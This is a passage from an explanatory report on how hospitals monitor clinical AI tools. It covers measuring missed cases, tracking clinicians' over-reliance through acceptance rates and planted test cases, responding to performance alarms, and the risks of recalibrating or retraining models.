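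Hospitals can also have experts review a sample of charts or images. This works particularly well for imaging AI, because treating a brain bleed doesn't remove it from the original scan. For a sepsis tool, reviewers would have to judge whether a treated patient would otherwise have become septic, and they may disagree.

The sample must include patients the tool didn't flag, or it can't reveal missed cases. In the first section's example, 20 of 830 unflagged patients had the condition, so a random sample of 100 of their charts would contain only two or three missed cases. Reviewing more patients who scored just below the threshold would probably find more, but the analysts would then need to weight the results to match the whole ward.

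### Monitoring clinicians' reliance on the tool

A tool's accuracy can stay the same while clinicians become more or less careful with it. *AI Monitoring*, guidance from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, recommends tracking a tool's statistical performance, patients' outcomes, and whether clinicians use the tool and act on its advice.

Acceptance and override rates are easy to collect from logs, but they can hide a serious change. Suppose a tool gives 200 pieces of advice in a month, 20 of them wrong:

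| | First month | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed | 162 of 180 | 156 of 180 |
| Wrong advice followed | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Overall acceptance | 85% | 85% |

The overall acceptance rate for a tool's advice can stay the same even when clinicians go from following 40% of the wrong advice to following 70%. To notice this, the hospital has to find out which advice was wrong and calculate the acceptance rate for those cases separately. A high override rate is equally ambiguous on its own, since staff may be ignoring good advice or catching bad advice.

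The hospital could record clinicians' opinions before the software's answer appears, to separate automation bias from mistakes the clinicians would have made alone. Doing this for only a random sample of cases would save time.

A good tool rarely makes errors, so one clinician may see only a few in a year. The hospital could add planted test cases to the normal reading list, such as an old scan on which the software is known to miss a cancer. Readers would know that such cases exist but not which ones they are. If a radiologist followed the software on 8 of 20 planted errors, the true rate at which they follow its errors could be anywhere from about 22% to 61%, so the results are better suited to assessing a department than an individual. The hospital would also have to keep planted cases out of real patients' records and make sure they didn't delay urgent scans.

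Monitoring can reveal problems with how clinicians rely on a tool. El Arab and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Rohren and colleagues that combined radiology reports with expert review. The study linked false positives to the make of scanner and to image artefacts, and documented one probable case of automation bias.

### How much hospitals have documented

Most of the US hospitals that use predictive models said in the AHA survey that they monitor them, but published accounts of how they do it are scarce. Andersen and colleagues searched the literature up to November 2023 and found 39 sources that described a specific monitoring method. Only nine reported a clinical test or implementation of the method, and two thirds of the 39 were opinion papers, narrative reviews or simulations. The one official guideline they found seemed to rely on hospitals having easy access to the correct diagnoses.

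El Arab and colleagues' review, which covers studies up to February 2026, found little direct evidence from live use, and most of it came from radiology departments in wealthy countries. The better examples measured more than accuracy. Cook and colleagues, for instance, also tracked how often images failed to reach the software, while Thomas and colleagues had consultants read cases a second time and looked for patients who came back.

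The survey and the reviews may both be right. IHI reports that most organisations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews. A hospital could fairly count these as monitoring but would have little reason to publish them. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* says that US and European regulators encourage monitoring without specifying how to detect a decline in performance.

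### Acting on an alarm

An alarm is useful only if it is somebody's job to respond. IHI describes organisations that share responsibility for each model between a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. That covers the necessary skills, but three owners can each assume that another is dealing with the problem. The alarm should therefore go to the person with the authority to switch the tool off. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* also recommends recording what staff do in response, which would help the next team that sees the same pattern.

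The team should start with the explanations that are easiest to check. Somebody may have changed a drug code or a laboratory unit, or the vendor may have installed a new version. If the inputs and software are sound, the team can look at outcomes and at how staff have been using the tool.

| What the team finds | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| Missing, late or wrongly coded inputs | Repair the data feed, and suspend the tool meanwhile if many patients are affected |
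| Good ranking but inaccurate risks | Recalibrate, then check the alert threshold |
| Poor ranking across most patients | Retrain or replace the model |
| Poor performance on one ward, scanner or patient group | Restrict the tool to the patients for whom it still works |
| Staff following wrong advice more often | Change the display or workflow, and restrict use if that fails |
| Dangerous errors with no known cause | Switch the tool off while the team investigates |

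A hospital often can't retrain a commercial model itself, but it can change the threshold, restrict the tool's use or turn it off while it waits for the vendor.

Updating a model at every sign of change can make it worse. Suppose a hospital recalibrates an already well-calibrated model each month on 300 patients, 30 of whom have the condition. Chance alone would make the predicted odds wrong by about a fifth or more in roughly one month in three. If the hospital used a year's data instead, the typical error would be about 6%. More complicated updates generally need more data because they have more parameters to estimate.

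Retraining can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model learns from new patients but becomes less accurate on older kinds of case. Guan and colleagues warn that this could create blind spots for rare diseases or particular groups of patients. Developers can reduce the risk by mixing old cases into the new training data or leaving parts of the model unchanged. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* points out that the new data also reflect staff acting on the alerts, so retraining may remove useful signals.

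In the Toronto study, updating the model when the pipeline detected a shift worked better than updating it on a fixed schedule. The best settings used the previous 60 days of data and an update interval of 120 days, while longer training led to forgetting and overfitting (learning chance patterns). Subasri and colleagues caution that the best settings will differ between models and hospitals. They also report that updating beat an unchanged model during the pandemic, but the size of the benefit is doubtful. The printed gain of 0.44 in AUROC is possible only if the unchanged model scored 0.56 or less, far below its results elsewhere in the paper.

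An updated model is in effect a new tool, so it needs a new silent trial. The hospital can run it alongside the old version on the same patients and switch only if it performs better, including in the groups where the old version performed well.
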